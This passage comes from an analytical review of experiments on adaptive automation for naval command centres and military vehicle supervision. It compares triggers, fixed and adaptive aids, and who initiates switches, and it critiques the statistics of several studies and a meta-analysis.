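The trial did not show that adaptive automation reduced the workload officers felt. Their unchanged ratings have two plausible explanations. Reading the machine's announcements and checking its work may have taken as much effort as the automation saved. Or the officers may have used the saved effort on distant contacts that they would otherwise have left alone. The second explanation fits the non-adaptive runs, in which officers seem to have kept their effort steady by lowering their goals.

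### More automation or better timing

A more basic limit is that the trial compared an adaptive system that could reach higher levels of automation with a fixed system that stayed at CONSENT. The systems therefore differed both in how much the machine did and in whether its share changed with the officer's needs. A fixed system that always identified neutral and friendly tracks at VETO might have been just as fast, and it would not have needed a trigger or caused surprises.

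All the scenarios were busy, which makes this more likely. If an officer is near overload for most of a 20-minute run, an adaptive system will spend much of the run at its higher settings and behave much like a fixed one. The case for adapting depends on quiet periods, when a permanently high level leaves the officer with too little to do. The trial had no quiet periods, so it could not test one of the claims Neerincx lists for the design, that a lower level of automation at such times keeps the user engaged and able to detect important objects in time.

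Related Dutch work gives some support to the idea that no single level of automation suits every situation. TNO evaluated support for ship control centres by comparing manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation in three scenarios. The effect of the level on experts' ratings of performance depended on the scenario (*p* = .025). This is a reason to vary the level, but the crews were dealing with fires and technical failures, and TNO compared fixed levels, not a system that switched between them.

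### One person doing a team's work

Each participant did alone the work that a team shares in a real command centre. Someone doing a whole team's work has more to gain from automation than someone who shares it, so the effect could well be smaller in a full team.

For the warfare officers, the machine may have done the work of the missing assistant, who would normally handle the easy tracks. A navy that wants smaller crews might find this the most interesting interpretation of the result. To test it, the researchers would have had to compare a warfare officer alone in the adaptive mode with a warfare officer and an assistant in the fixed mode.

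Teams also face problems that a lone officer does not. Team members share the same picture, and a switch made because one of them is overloaded changes who is handling a track that another may be relying on. The others would need to know about the switch.

The officers also had little experience with the adaptive mode. The eight of them completed sixteen 20-minute runs in this mode, a combined total of about five hours and 20 minutes, which is less than one eight-hour watch. If the machine made one dangerous mistake in every 20 hours of use, there would be about a 77% chance of seeing no such mistake in the whole trial. The trial could therefore have found no negative side effects even if the error rate was higher than any captain would tolerate.

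The experimenters who answered the chat also had an interest in a smooth run, and the simulated opponents followed a script. A real smuggler might have changed course after noticing that the helicopter had gone elsewhere.

### What the officers thought

Participants trusted the system equally in both modes, which is mildly reassuring because they did not lose confidence when it took more authority. They also did not rate the adaptive mode more highly, though the introduction on the first day might have encouraged them to. But each participant used the adaptive mode for only about 40 minutes, and people can give the same score for different reasons. One officer may have found the system reliable, while another may have been too busy to notice what it was doing.

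Trust is also a poor substitute for acceptance here, because the participants could not choose whether to use the adaptive mode. The system took over tracks when its trigger fired. Participants could intervene at VETO, so the number of interventions would have partly indicated how willing they were to leave the work to the machine. Letting them choose the mode for one last run would have been a better test.

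The debriefings were an opportunity to ask the officers what they thought of the automation, but De Greef and Arciszewski quote only one remark from a participant, about his workload rating. Neerincx's lecture does not report the officers' opinions either, but it does mention that users were sometimes "overruled by a system decision" after they had already made their own, which bears directly on acceptance. He also lists software bugs, which may have caused some of the overruling.

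Being overruled in this way is worse than receiving unwanted advice. An officer might label a fishing boat suspect because of something the helicopter crew reported, then find it marked neutral because a switch had moved such boats into the machine's group. The officer's reason would be lost along with the label. This is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that there were no negative side effects, unless the statement covers only the effects that were measured, such as workload and situation awareness.

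In the refinement Neerincx presents next, the system marks the tracks it has been handling when the level of automation drops, so that the officer can inspect them and catch up. That would help an officer take work back, but it would not stop the machine from replacing an officer's label. A simple rule could prevent this by allowing the machine to flag a track that an officer has identified in person, but not to change its label. However, an overloaded officer's old labels would then stay in place until someone had time to review them, and stale labels are one of the things adaptive automation is supposed to prevent.

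### After the trial

In *Situated cognitive engineering*, Neerincx, te Brake and colleagues (2008) presented the support for handling tracks as an application of the method of that name. Designers using the method derive requirements, build a prototype, then test it with users and refine it in rounds.

*Combining adaptive automation and adaptive teams in a naval command centre* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2008), a four-page conference paper, takes up teamwork, which the single-user trial had left out. It combines two ways of relieving an officer, moving work to a machine and moving it to a colleague. A colleague can ask why a contact looked suspicious, which the Dutch software could not do. But the same attack may overload the colleague too, while the machine's capacity hardly depends on the number of tracks. The eight-officer trial offers no evidence on how to choose between the two.

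The two researchers then turned to a more detailed description of the whole operation, but had not yet done experiments on it. De Greef continued to study the division of work in a doctoral thesis at Delft, *ePartners for dynamic task allocation and coordination* (2012).

The Dutch defence ministry supported the programme, and CAMS-Force Vision, a software company associated with the navy, paid for de Greef and Arciszewski's 2007 study of triggers. The navy had also commissioned earlier TNO work on command-centre support. *New MMI concepts for situation assessment and decision making* (2003) describes that work and includes a first user evaluation, which suggested that officers worked more efficiently with the new tools. However, there is no public evidence that the Royal Netherlands Navy put this form of adaptive automation into service on a ship or tried it at sea with a full command team.

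## Adaptive against fixed automation in other command tasks

The Dutch trial could not separate the benefit of adapting the automation from the benefit of having more of it. A fairer comparison uses the same aid in both conditions and varies only the rule for switching it on. Researchers funded by the US Army made such comparisons in simulations of one person supervising uncrewed vehicles. Much like a naval operator, the supervisor divides attention between several displays, receives messages by voice and text, and uses a map that changes while they are looking elsewhere.

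### One person and two uncrewed vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, report two experiments with a simulated five-minute reconnaissance mission. Each participant supervised an aircraft and a ground vehicle. When the aircraft detected a possible target, the participant had six seconds to zoom in and label it "enemy" or "unknown" before it disappeared. In the second experiment, the aircraft detected 20 possible targets per mission. The ground vehicle stopped seven times, at obstacles or points of interest, and waited for an order to continue or take another route. Participants also had to acknowledge their own call sign on the radio and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector.

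Participants' performance on another task controlled the aid. Eight times per mission an icon on the map jumped two grid squares, and participants had to press the space bar if they noticed. People often miss such changes when something else flashes at the same moment, an effect called change blindness. In the first experiment, 16 young adults working without automation noticed 13% of the jumps that coincided with a flashing alert from the ground vehicle, and 35% of those that occurred while they were working with the aircraft.

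The second experiment also had 16 young adults, who each completed 12 missions. The aid was a program that detected and identified the aircraft's targets. In the manual condition it was never available. In the fixed condition it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition the software switched it on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps. Once on, it stayed on until the end of the mission. The radio task was easy in half of the missions and hard in the other half.

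| Measure | Manual | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge a call sign in the second half | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition was significantly better than the fixed one on every measure except the situation awareness questions. The article gives the relative gain in changes noticed as 54% in one place and 34% in another, and the percentages in the table support the lower figure. An earlier summary of the experiment, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describes the situation awareness results as matching those for map changes. Both aids did beat manual work on both measures, but the adaptive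 aid was significantly better than the fixed one only for map changes.

The questions are a doubtful measure. Guessing would get half of them right, so a score of 29.7% suggests that participants in the manual condition often didn't answer at all. Participants may have scored higher with an aid partly because they had more time to reply.

### Two nearly identical conditions

A more serious problem with the comparison between the fixed and adaptive aid is that almost everyone scored below the threshold, and so got the aid in the adaptive condition too. Each participant completed four adaptive missions, 64 in total. The aid came on in all 32 missions with the hard radio task and in 28 of the 32 with the easy one. In those 60 missions, the aid was the same as in the fixed condition, started at the same moment and lasted as long.

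The other four missions can't account for the adaptive condition's advantage. Even if withholding the aid had raised the share of changes noticed from none to all in each of them, the average would have risen by only

(4/64) × 100 = 6.25 percentage points,

whereas the reported difference is 14.9 points. Parasuraman and colleagues also state that the results were the same when they excluded the participants who had not received the aid. The advantage therefore appeared among people for whom "adaptive" and "fixed" meant the same thing.

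Chance might explain the difference in changes noticed (*p* < .02), but it poorly explains the difference in workload ratings (*p* < .001). The conditions may have differed in some other way, such as in the scenarios or what participants expected, but the article reports no such difference. The experiment is good evidence that automatic target recognition helps an overloaded person, but weak evidence that switching it on according to performance adds any benefit. The aid never switched off during a mission, so the experiment also did not test intermittent help.

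The trigger was also coarse, because four jumps allow only scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Someone who notices half of all changes in the long run would still score below 50% in about 31% of missions. In the first block of easy missions, three people scored too high to receive the aid, and the other 13 caught up with them in the second half of the mission. The researchers conclude from this that adaptive automation evens out performance. But a high score on four jumps is partly luck, so the two groups would probably have moved closer together even without the aid.

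This trigger would be hard to use on a warship. The simulation software registered when an icon jumped and received a key press if the participant noticed. A combat management system also registers when a track moves, but an officer has no reason to report noticing it.

### Control that follows the load

Cosenzo, Chen and colleagues (2010) tested adaptive automation in a later Army simulation, reported in *Adaptive Automation Effects On Operator Performance During A Reconnaissance Mission*. Operators in a generic military crew station worked with a ground robot, looked for hostile targets and kept track of the wider mission on a map. In the manual condition they steered the robot remotely throughout. In the fixed condition the robot was always semi-autonomous, and in the adaptive condition its autonomy changed with the task load.

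| Change in task load | Situation awareness | Detection of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high | Better with fixed and adaptive than with manual control | Fell less with manual and adaptive than with fixed control |
| High to low | No difference reported | Better with adaptive than with manual or fixed control |

This is better evidence for adapting than the two-vehicle experiment, because the conditions really differed. Fixed semi-autonomy protected situation awareness when the load rose but somewhat reduced threat detection. Manual control had the opposite pattern. The adaptive condition avoided both problems and did best when the load fell, which is when permanent automation would be expected to leave the operator with too little to do.

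However, the experimenters set the task load themselves, so the robot's autonomy could follow the real load without estimating it. A system on a ship would have to infer the load from track counts or late answers, and would sometimes switch at the wrong time. The experiment therefore shows what adaptive automation might achieve with a very good trigger.

### Aids that make mistakes

A target recogniser or an identification program will sometimes be wrong, and how much harm its mistakes do depends on how it presents its results. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants, helped by an automated aid, had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. A second ranked all the pairings, a third showed the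 best three and a fourth recommended one. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

When the advice was correct, the three versions that ranked or recommended improved accuracy more than the plain list and also sped up decisions. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three but not with the list. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, apparently because people who rarely saw a mistake had stopped checking.

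Rovira's aid was always available. An adaptive aid is riskier in one way, because it appears when the operator is busiest and has the least time to check it. But an operator who does the task alone in quieter periods keeps a sense of what a correct answer looks like. In 2011, De Visser and Parasuraman tested adaptive help from imperfect aids in a series of experiments on human-robot teams. According to Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, participants reported a lower workload with the adaptive aid than with a fixed aid or none. By the end of the session, they also trusted the adaptive aid significantly more than other participants trusted the fixed one.

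Johnson attributes the higher trust to the aid being activated only when workload was high. That is plausible, but higher trust in an aid that makes mistakes helps only if people still catch the mistakes. Participants who see the aid only when workload is high see less of its work, so they have fewer chances to learn where it fails.

### Five kinds of help in naval air surveillance

These experiments used tasks from land warfare. In Britain, researchers at the Defence Research Agency studied how to divide naval work in the early 1990s, which they called task or function allocation. Gregory, Jordan, Cook and Narborough-Hall reported in 1993 on using task analysis to assess how future operations rooms should be organised. A year later Corbridge, Martin and Purdy wrote *Allocating tasks in future naval systems*. Neither report was published, so there are no public results to compare with the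 Dutch trial.

Fraunhofer FKIE, the institute behind RASMUS, later ran a naval experiment comparing five kinds of adaptive help, reported in *Adapting interaction to address critical user states of high workload* (Fuchs, Hochgeschurz and colleagues, 2020). The help was meant to address high workload and attention on the wrong task. Twenty-four participants, 18 men and six women, performed a simulated air surveillance task. The experiment had one condition for each kind of help and a control condition.

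The five kinds differ in how much of the user's work they take over. Automation does a task for the user, as when the earlier prototype identified distant contacts. Scheduling changes when tasks reach the user, who still has to do them. Visual cueing draws attention to an important contact, decluttering removes less important items from the display, and context-sensitive help offers guidance on the current task.

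Two of the five kinds of adaptation significantly shortened the average time a participant spent in a critical state. Two more showed a trend in the same direction, and the fifth showed neither. The abstract does not name the kinds in each group, but only one of the five takes over a task, so at least one of the two with a significant effect must have shortened critical states without taking work away from the user.

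This matters for acceptance as well as performance, because an officer who would refuse to let the machine identify a contact might not object to an arrow pointing at it. Rovira's results also favour this kind of help when the machine is fallible, since a misplaced arrow distracts the officer only briefly, while the officer may not check a wrong label. In the Toulouse experiment with air traffic control students, the aid changed only the display too. But this kind of help does not reduce the number of decisions, so an officer who has 30 contacts to identify and time for only 20 still needs someone or something else to handle the other ten.

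According to *What to Automate* (2013), changing the level of automation can temporarily reduce the operator's performance. Display changes may disrupt performance less, since the operator does not have to work out who is now responsible for a task. However, a display that keeps hiding and restoring items could also confuse people.

The German outcome measure favours some kinds of help over others. Automation directly reduces the number of open tasks and mouse clicks, which count as signs of high workload under rules like those of RASMUS, so the diagnosis may end even if the user feels no relief. A cue that makes the user click on the most important contact ends a diagnosis of misplaced attention almost by definition. A shorter critical state is a good sign, but it does not show that users identified more contacts correctly.

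The experiment also had no condition in which the help was always on. If a cleaner display shortens periods of high workload, a designer might keep it clean all the time. *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011) came closer to testing this question. One version of its support directed people's attention according to the needs of the task alone. A more restrained version did so only when the system estimated that the person was not already paying attention. The researchers expected the restrained version to produce the best performance, but the overall results did not confirm this. Highly competent participants in particular trusted the system more when it adapted its support to them. Adapting attention cues may therefore make people more willing to accept help without improving their performance as much.

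### A meta-analysis of 35 studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and can detect effects that a trial with eight or 16 people would miss. Johnson searched for studies published between January 2000 and August 2025, found 280 records, examined about 50 articles in full and kept 35 studies. She converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations:

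*g* = *J* × (mean with adaptive automation − mean without it)/*s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a correction factor slightly below one that removes a bias in small samples. For measures where lower is better, such as workload, the sign is reversed so that a positive *g* always means improvement. The last column below gives each value as a percentage, assuming normally distributed scores.

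| Outcome | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average person with adaptive automation would outperform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, limits not stated | 66% |

"Safety" here mostly means situation awareness and the response to failures, since laboratory studies seldom have accidents to count. The benefits appear moderate, as one might expect, and are generally in the same direction as those in the military experiments. The gain is largest for workload, the problem adaptive automation was invented to solve.

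But Johnson's figures do not show whether adaptive automation beats fixed automation, because they average comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work. In the experiment with two uncrewed vehicles, for example, the adaptive aid lowered the workload rating by 18.7 points compared with manual work, but by only 8.7 compared with the fixed aid. Averaging the two gives 13.7, which overstates the advantage over the fixed aid by more than half. The meta-analysis also includes systems in which the user makes the switch, which this report calls adaptable rather than adaptive.

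The numbers look too neat. All the estimates are multiples of 0.05, and the three printed confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of them. The width of an interval depends on how many studies measured the outcome, how many people took part and how much the results varied. Identical widths for performance, safety and workload are therefore surprising, and the values are best treated as approximate.

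The tasks include process control, aviation, supervision of several drones and help with manufacturing. An average over such different work is useful only if readers know how much the effect varies. Johnson says in the method section that the analysis will include two standard measures of this variation, Cochran's *Q* and *I*². The second estimates how much of the variation between studies is more than chance. Johnson reports neither in the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the true effect on performance averages 0.35 but varies between kinds of work with a standard deviation of 0.3. Adaptive automation would then make performance worse in about 12% of these kinds of work, and a navy could not tell from the average whether its command centre's work was among them.

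Johnson reports that about half of the 35 studies found better performance, and that effects tended to be strongest in fast, high-risk work such as military drone control. This is encouraging for naval use, but readers cannot check the finding because the article does not list the studies. Its references also omit two works it cites on workload, Park (2018) and Wang (2020). Only two studies tested skills by having people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

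### Performance triggers and the Dutch result

Johnson also compared triggers and found that those based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. She suggests that people may see help after a mistake as a correction, or worry that they will lose control whenever they falter. An operator who could have recovered from a small error may be annoyed when the machine intervenes.

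This seems to conflict with the Dutch trial, where most switches came from performance measures and identification became much faster. The published test gives a rough idea of the size of that effect in Johnson's units. If the 32 runs are treated as separate, *F* = 12.0 corresponds to

*g* ≈ 0.975 × √12.0 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 1.2,

more than three times her average for performance. The experiment with two uncrewed vehicles also used a performance trigger and reported large gains.

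The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the gain from automation depends on what the help does as well as when the trigger switches it on. In the Dutch trial, the machine assigned labels almost instantly, so any trigger that switched it on often enough would have cut identification times sharply. Workload and trust depend more on how people experience the switch, and neither changed detectably. That fits Johnson's ranking, although the trial was small.

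Her ranking is weak evidence against performance triggers. She gives no effect size for any type of trigger and does not say how many studies used each. The studies also differed in their tasks, aids and participants, so a trigger may have ranked highest because researchers paired it with a better aid. A fair test would compare triggers on the same task with the same aid.

Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, compared two performance triggers. The participants, young US Air Force lieutenants and students from local colleges, supervised several simulated drones. The system checked their completion times on several tasks against set limits and used the results to change the level of automation for one task, image analysis. One trigger counted all the tasks equally, while the other gave more weight to higher-priority tasks.

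Overall performance did not differ significantly between the versions. But participants with the weighted trigger were significantly less surprised by what the automation did, and they tended to think that its changes matched their performance better. Some of the inconsistency Johnson found may therefore come from crude performance measures, and better measures might make the same kind of trigger easier for operators to accept. Participants still said they would prefer automation that responded to their workload.

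Miller designed the weighted trigger partly because of a participant in an earlier study by Calhoun and colleagues (2012). This person quickly completed an easy task, checking the health of the vehicles, and so kept the automation at a low level. The trigger in that study recorded good performance while the other tasks suffered.

An unweighted trigger on a warship could fail in the same way even if nobody deliberately manipulated it. Suppose an officer answers nine signals about airliners in 10 seconds each but takes two minutes to answer one about a low, fast contact. The average response time is 21 seconds, well below the 35.9 seconds at which the 2007 Dutch rule would have triggered help.

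## Who makes the switch: the machine, the operator or both

Once a trigger detects that an officer may need help, the system still needs a rule for who may act on it. In the Dutch trial, the software changed the division of work without asking the officer, within the limits of its working agreements. It could instead have warned the officer first, asked for permission, or left the decision to them.

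### Four ways to make a switch

Suppose an officer has 30 tracks to identify, 21 of them neutral or friendly, and the signals are piling up. The system could take over those 21 tracks in any of four ways.

| Who makes the switch | What the system does | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, unasked | Starts identifying the 21 tracks | Notice the change |
| The machine, after a warning | Announces the change and makes it a few seconds later | Object in time, if they disagree |
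| The operator, on the machine's proposal | Shows a prompt and waits | Read the prompt and answer it |
| The operator alone | Nothing until the officer acts | Recognise the overload and hand over the tracks |

The authority to make a switch is separate from the authority to do the task. An officer may approve a switch that puts identification at VETO, after which the machine labels tracks without waiting for approval. A system can also take over work by one method and return it by another. It might take over tracks automatically during an attack but return them only on request, so that a sudden return does not overload the officer again.

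De Greef and Arciszewski note that a colleague may notice the overload before either the officer or the software does, and that some researchers call this adaptable automation because the machine did not start the change. A system that proposes a switch and waits is strictly adaptable too, since only the operator can make the change. Many researchers still call it adaptive because the machine detects the need.

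### Too busy to ask

De Greef and Arciszewski doubted that an overloaded officer would ask for help, and Rouse had raised a similar concern in 1988. In a passage that Inagaki (2003) quotes in *Adaptive Automation*, Rouse wrote that people who most need an aid are likely to "have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Anyone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor it could probably do the task alone.

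Rouse's argument depends on how much work it takes to delegate. Handing over one airliner is hardly worthwhile if the officer can identify it at a glance, but handing over 21 routine tracks with one key press could save several minutes. Even then, the officer has to realise that help is needed. Inagaki cites a 1993 experiment by Harris and colleagues in which tired participants became less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to. In 1994, Harris and others found that when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial than letting the computer decide.

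A takeover that the officer did not request avoids these problems but can come as a surprise. An officer busy directing a helicopter may not notice that the machine has started labelling the fishing boats, and may later mistake its labels for their own. An officer who has deliberately left distant contacts for later may also resent software that treats this decision as a failure. In other laboratory work that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they turned on the automation themselves, and a computer-initiated switch had a slight disadvantage.

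The choice is easier if the system can predict the overload and ask while the officer still has time to answer. But some predictions will be wrong, and an officer who has answered several needless prompts may start ignoring them.

### NASA's five switching methods

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) compared ways of switching in two experiments for NASA. In the first, 17 students had to keep the water in two reservoirs within limits, watch four gauges and click on a bar when it turned red. Only the gauge task could be automated. Under one method, the student turned the automation on and off. Under the other four, the computer turned it on when performance fell, and either the computer or the student turned it off. The computer measured performance either on the reservoir task alone or on all three tasks.

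The method made no significant difference to control of the reservoirs, but it did affect how many critical gauge readings students caught. Those who controlled every switch caught 86%, while those whose computer monitored all three tasks caught 93% or 95%, depending on who turned the automation off. This gain came with much heavier use of automation.

The students had a reason to reset the gauges themselves, because only manual resets earned them points. They averaged 1,714 points when they controlled the switching, compared with 1,367 under the lowest-scoring computer method. When Montgomery added estimated points for automatic resets, the averages became 1,872 and 1,869. People who refuse help may therefore be responding to how others judge their work. An officer whose superiors reward a complete, personally checked picture has a similar reason to refuse help.

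Switches that the students had not requested also caused confusion. Montgomery counted how often students pressed a gauge key while the computer was already doing the task. They made this mistake on 1.4% of automated display updates when they controlled every switch. The rate was 6.1% when the computer turned the automation on and the students turned it off, and 9.4% when the computer did both.

In the second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery tried a compromise in which the computer sounded a tone when it determined that a switch was needed, but the student had to press the key. If the student ignored the prompts, the mode display changed color in steps from white to red. Students caught 89.5% of the critical readings with this method and 95.1% when the computer turned on the automation itself. Accidental key presses no longer differed significantly between these methods, and Montgomery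 suggests that making the switch themselves helped the students remember which mode they were in. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing two experiments with different people and task settings.

Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared suggestions and commands more directly. Forty novices each completed one trial of an air traffic control task in which the computer suggested switches and one in which it ordered them. During automated periods, they performed significantly better after suggestions than after commands. Clamann found no evidence that suggestions interfered with demanding work such as decision-making, despite having expected this because considering them takes effort.

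### Brain activity or a button

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments in which asking people to control the automation had a disadvantage. Participants did a monitoring task and a resource management task while a third task, tracking, alternated between manual and automatic control. In the first experiment, with 40 students, changes in brain activity switched the tracking task for half of them. The system calculated an engagement index from the EEG over a 20-second window and updated it every two seconds.

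Each of the other students received the same schedule of switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. This design separates the timing of automation from its amount, which the Dutch trial could not do. The EEG-controlled group did not perform significantly better than their partners. But students prone to complacency (trusting automation without checking it) had better situation awareness when their own EEG controlled the switches.

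In the second experiment, half of the participants could press a button to automate tracking for 10 seconds. Their partners again received automation on the same schedule but couldn't control it. The button users did worse at resource management and reported a higher workload. Both groups received equal amounts of automation, so the difference was probably caused by the effort of deciding when to use it and pressing the button. Bailey and colleagues also compared the button users with the EEG-controlled group from the first experiment. The only significant difference was that the button users had a higher workload.

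These results support Rouse, but the button was a clumsy form of control. Participants had to press it six times to keep the automation on for a minute. A switch that stayed on until they turned it off would have required far fewer decisions, so the experiment does not show that every form of operator control is as demanding.

A Swiss-funded experiment on stress, by contrast, found no clear performance advantage for any of three ways of switching automation. Thirty-six people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process and then worked on it for four hours, partly in noise. Predefined events switched the automation for one group, falling performance switched it for another, and the third group controlled it themselves. People who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those whose performance triggered the switches reported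 the highest workload, fatigue and anxiety. Having software step in after every lapse may itself be stressful, which would be a problem for the Dutch trigger.

In a related experiment, 60 people used the same simulation under three forms of operator control. They could change the automation freely, received prompts to consider a change, or had to choose. All three forms reduced the harmful effects of noise, so operators under moderate stress could still use automation they controlled. But laboratory noise is much less stressful than several missiles approaching at once.

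### The US Army experiment with 24 aviators

The most detailed recent comparison, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025), reports a test of 24 rated US Army aviators. The 23 men and one woman averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each completed four 10-minute runs, in varied order, at the Army's aeromedical research laboratory.

The aviators had to do four jobs at once on one screen. They turned off warning lights, changed radio settings when they heard their call sign, held a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and kept two fuel tanks near a set level. Automation could do any of the four about as well as a novice or slightly better. Its target score was 85% for tracking and 80% for the rest.

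A computer model triggered the handoffs, the laboratory's term for switches between person and machine. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of subtask states. The software had the scenario in advance, so it could also estimate workload five seconds ahead. When the score crossed an upper threshold, it chose the subtask whose automation should reduce workload the most. When the score fell below a lower threshold, it chose one to return to the operator.

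With a voluntary handoff, the switch for that subtask turned red to suggest automation or green to suggest taking the work back, and the aviator decided whether to change it. With a forced handoff, the software made the change itself. The aviator could not stop it, and could not start or end automation on any other subtask. Half of the runs used an opaque display, which showed only the row of switches. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave the aviator some influence over how the software made its decisions.

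Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust and comprehension, while the transparent display raised workload. Overall results were best with voluntary handoffs and an opaque display, and worst with forced handoffs and a transparent one. For Army aircraft, they recommend asking for consent by default, reserving forced handoffs for emergencies, and showing explanations mainly in training or on request.

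The averages support the advice on consent better than the advice on displays. The researchers reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. The table below shows the scores in their original direction.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload after the run (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
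| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score (higher is better) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Questions about what happens next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Viewing time on the fuel task during its automation | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
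| Rated trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Comprehension and radio scores were much higher on both displays when handoffs were voluntary (*p* < .001 for both measures). The comprehension result is partly trivial, because one question asked which tasks had been automatic during the previous round, and people remember a switch more easily if they made it themselves. Knowing which tasks are automatic is still useful in a command centre, where an officer may otherwise wrongly assume that the machine is watching a track.

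The evidence on trust is narrower than the conclusion suggests. Of the separate measures, only the time the aviators spent watching the automated fuel task differed significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs (*p* = .049). Their trust ratings did not. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust, but a person who may get the fuel task back without notice has good reason to watch it, however much they trust the automation. Watching less is also not always better when the automation is only about 80% reliable.

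The finding that transparency raised workload is even less secure. A combined analysis of ten measures gave a significant effect (*p* = .002), but the aviators rated their workload almost the same with both displays, and the heart and pupil measurements did not differ significantly. Only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly when analysed separately. Both were better with the transparent display according to the published averages, but the text of the Army report describes them as worse. Answers about what would happen next were also better with the transparent display, again contrary to the text. Either the averages or the interpretation must be wrong. An extra panel could plausibly distract a busy pilot, but these figures do not show that it did.

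Other research also gives reasons to show the explanation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting, which weakens the case for explanations on request. In Johnson's meta-analysis, trust was healthier when people could see why a switch occurred and quickly override it. For a command centre, one short line such as "21 routine tracks, 6 signals waiting" might be a sensible compromise between a full panel and no explanation.

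The Army experiment bears on Rouse's concern. Whether the software asked or acted had no significant overall effect on workload (*p* = .21), so answering prompts did not noticeably overload the aviators. However, the request was very simple. A switch changed colour, and the aviator could ignore it. Approving the transfer of 21 tracks takes more thought. The forced condition also allowed no veto, so the experiment provides little evidence about a machine that warns the operator and then acts.

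The aviators performed a laboratory task battery that, unlike command and control, did not require them to identify contacts, coordinate with a team or fire weapons. Missing a radio call only lowered their score, which is far less serious than missing a missile that could sink a ship.

### Calling a play

If people work better when they control the automation, designers can try to make that control easier. Gloria Calhoun, who led earlier work on drone supervision for the US Air Force, argued in 2022 for adaptable automation, which changes only on the operator's order, over adaptive automation. The operator has information that the software lacks, such as a change in the commander's priorities, and adaptable automation causes fewer surprises. The main objection is that giving orders takes work, but a good interface can reduce it.

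IMPACT, an American system for controlling teams of uncrewed vehicles, lets operators call "plays" to set a task without directing every step. The name comes from team sports, in which players practise a manoeuvre beforehand and the captain calls it by name. An operator might call a play to inspect a point on the map, and the software would work out the details, such as which vehicle to send and by what route.

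A naval officer could have a play for routine traffic. One command would put the identification of all neutral and friendly tracks at VETO, and another would take it back. This greatly weakens Rouse's objection, because the officer makes one decision instead of 21. But the officer must still recognise the need in time, and the experiment with tired participants suggests that people sometimes do not. A play must also fit the situation. If smugglers are hiding among the fishing boats, handing over all the boats with one command is convenient but dangerous.

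The designers of the American task manager accepted that letting users divide the work adds to the users' load. In return, users can see on the display which jobs are waiting and what the software is doing. If the software wrongly assumes that a user is overloaded and takes on more work, the user can spot the mistake from the software's growing list of tasks.

They also considered letting the software raise its own level of autonomy during an overload, but did not start with that approach. They proposed weighing the risk of giving a job to a less capable person or machine against the attention available. When the workload is light, the human should do more of the work to stay aware of the situation. When missed deadlines show that attention has run out, it may be worth giving the job to a less capable machine. They had not yet determined at what point this becomes worthwhile.

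### When waiting for consent takes too long

Even with a perfect interface, a person needs time to answer. Many designers hold that people should always have the final say, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to even the most advanced AI agents in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*. Inagaki considers the principle reasonable but not suitable for every occasion.

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. The rule for pilots is to abort the take-off below a speed called V1, and otherwise to continue and then make an emergency landing. But they may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide, and begin to stop the aircraft. If they abort too late, the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway.

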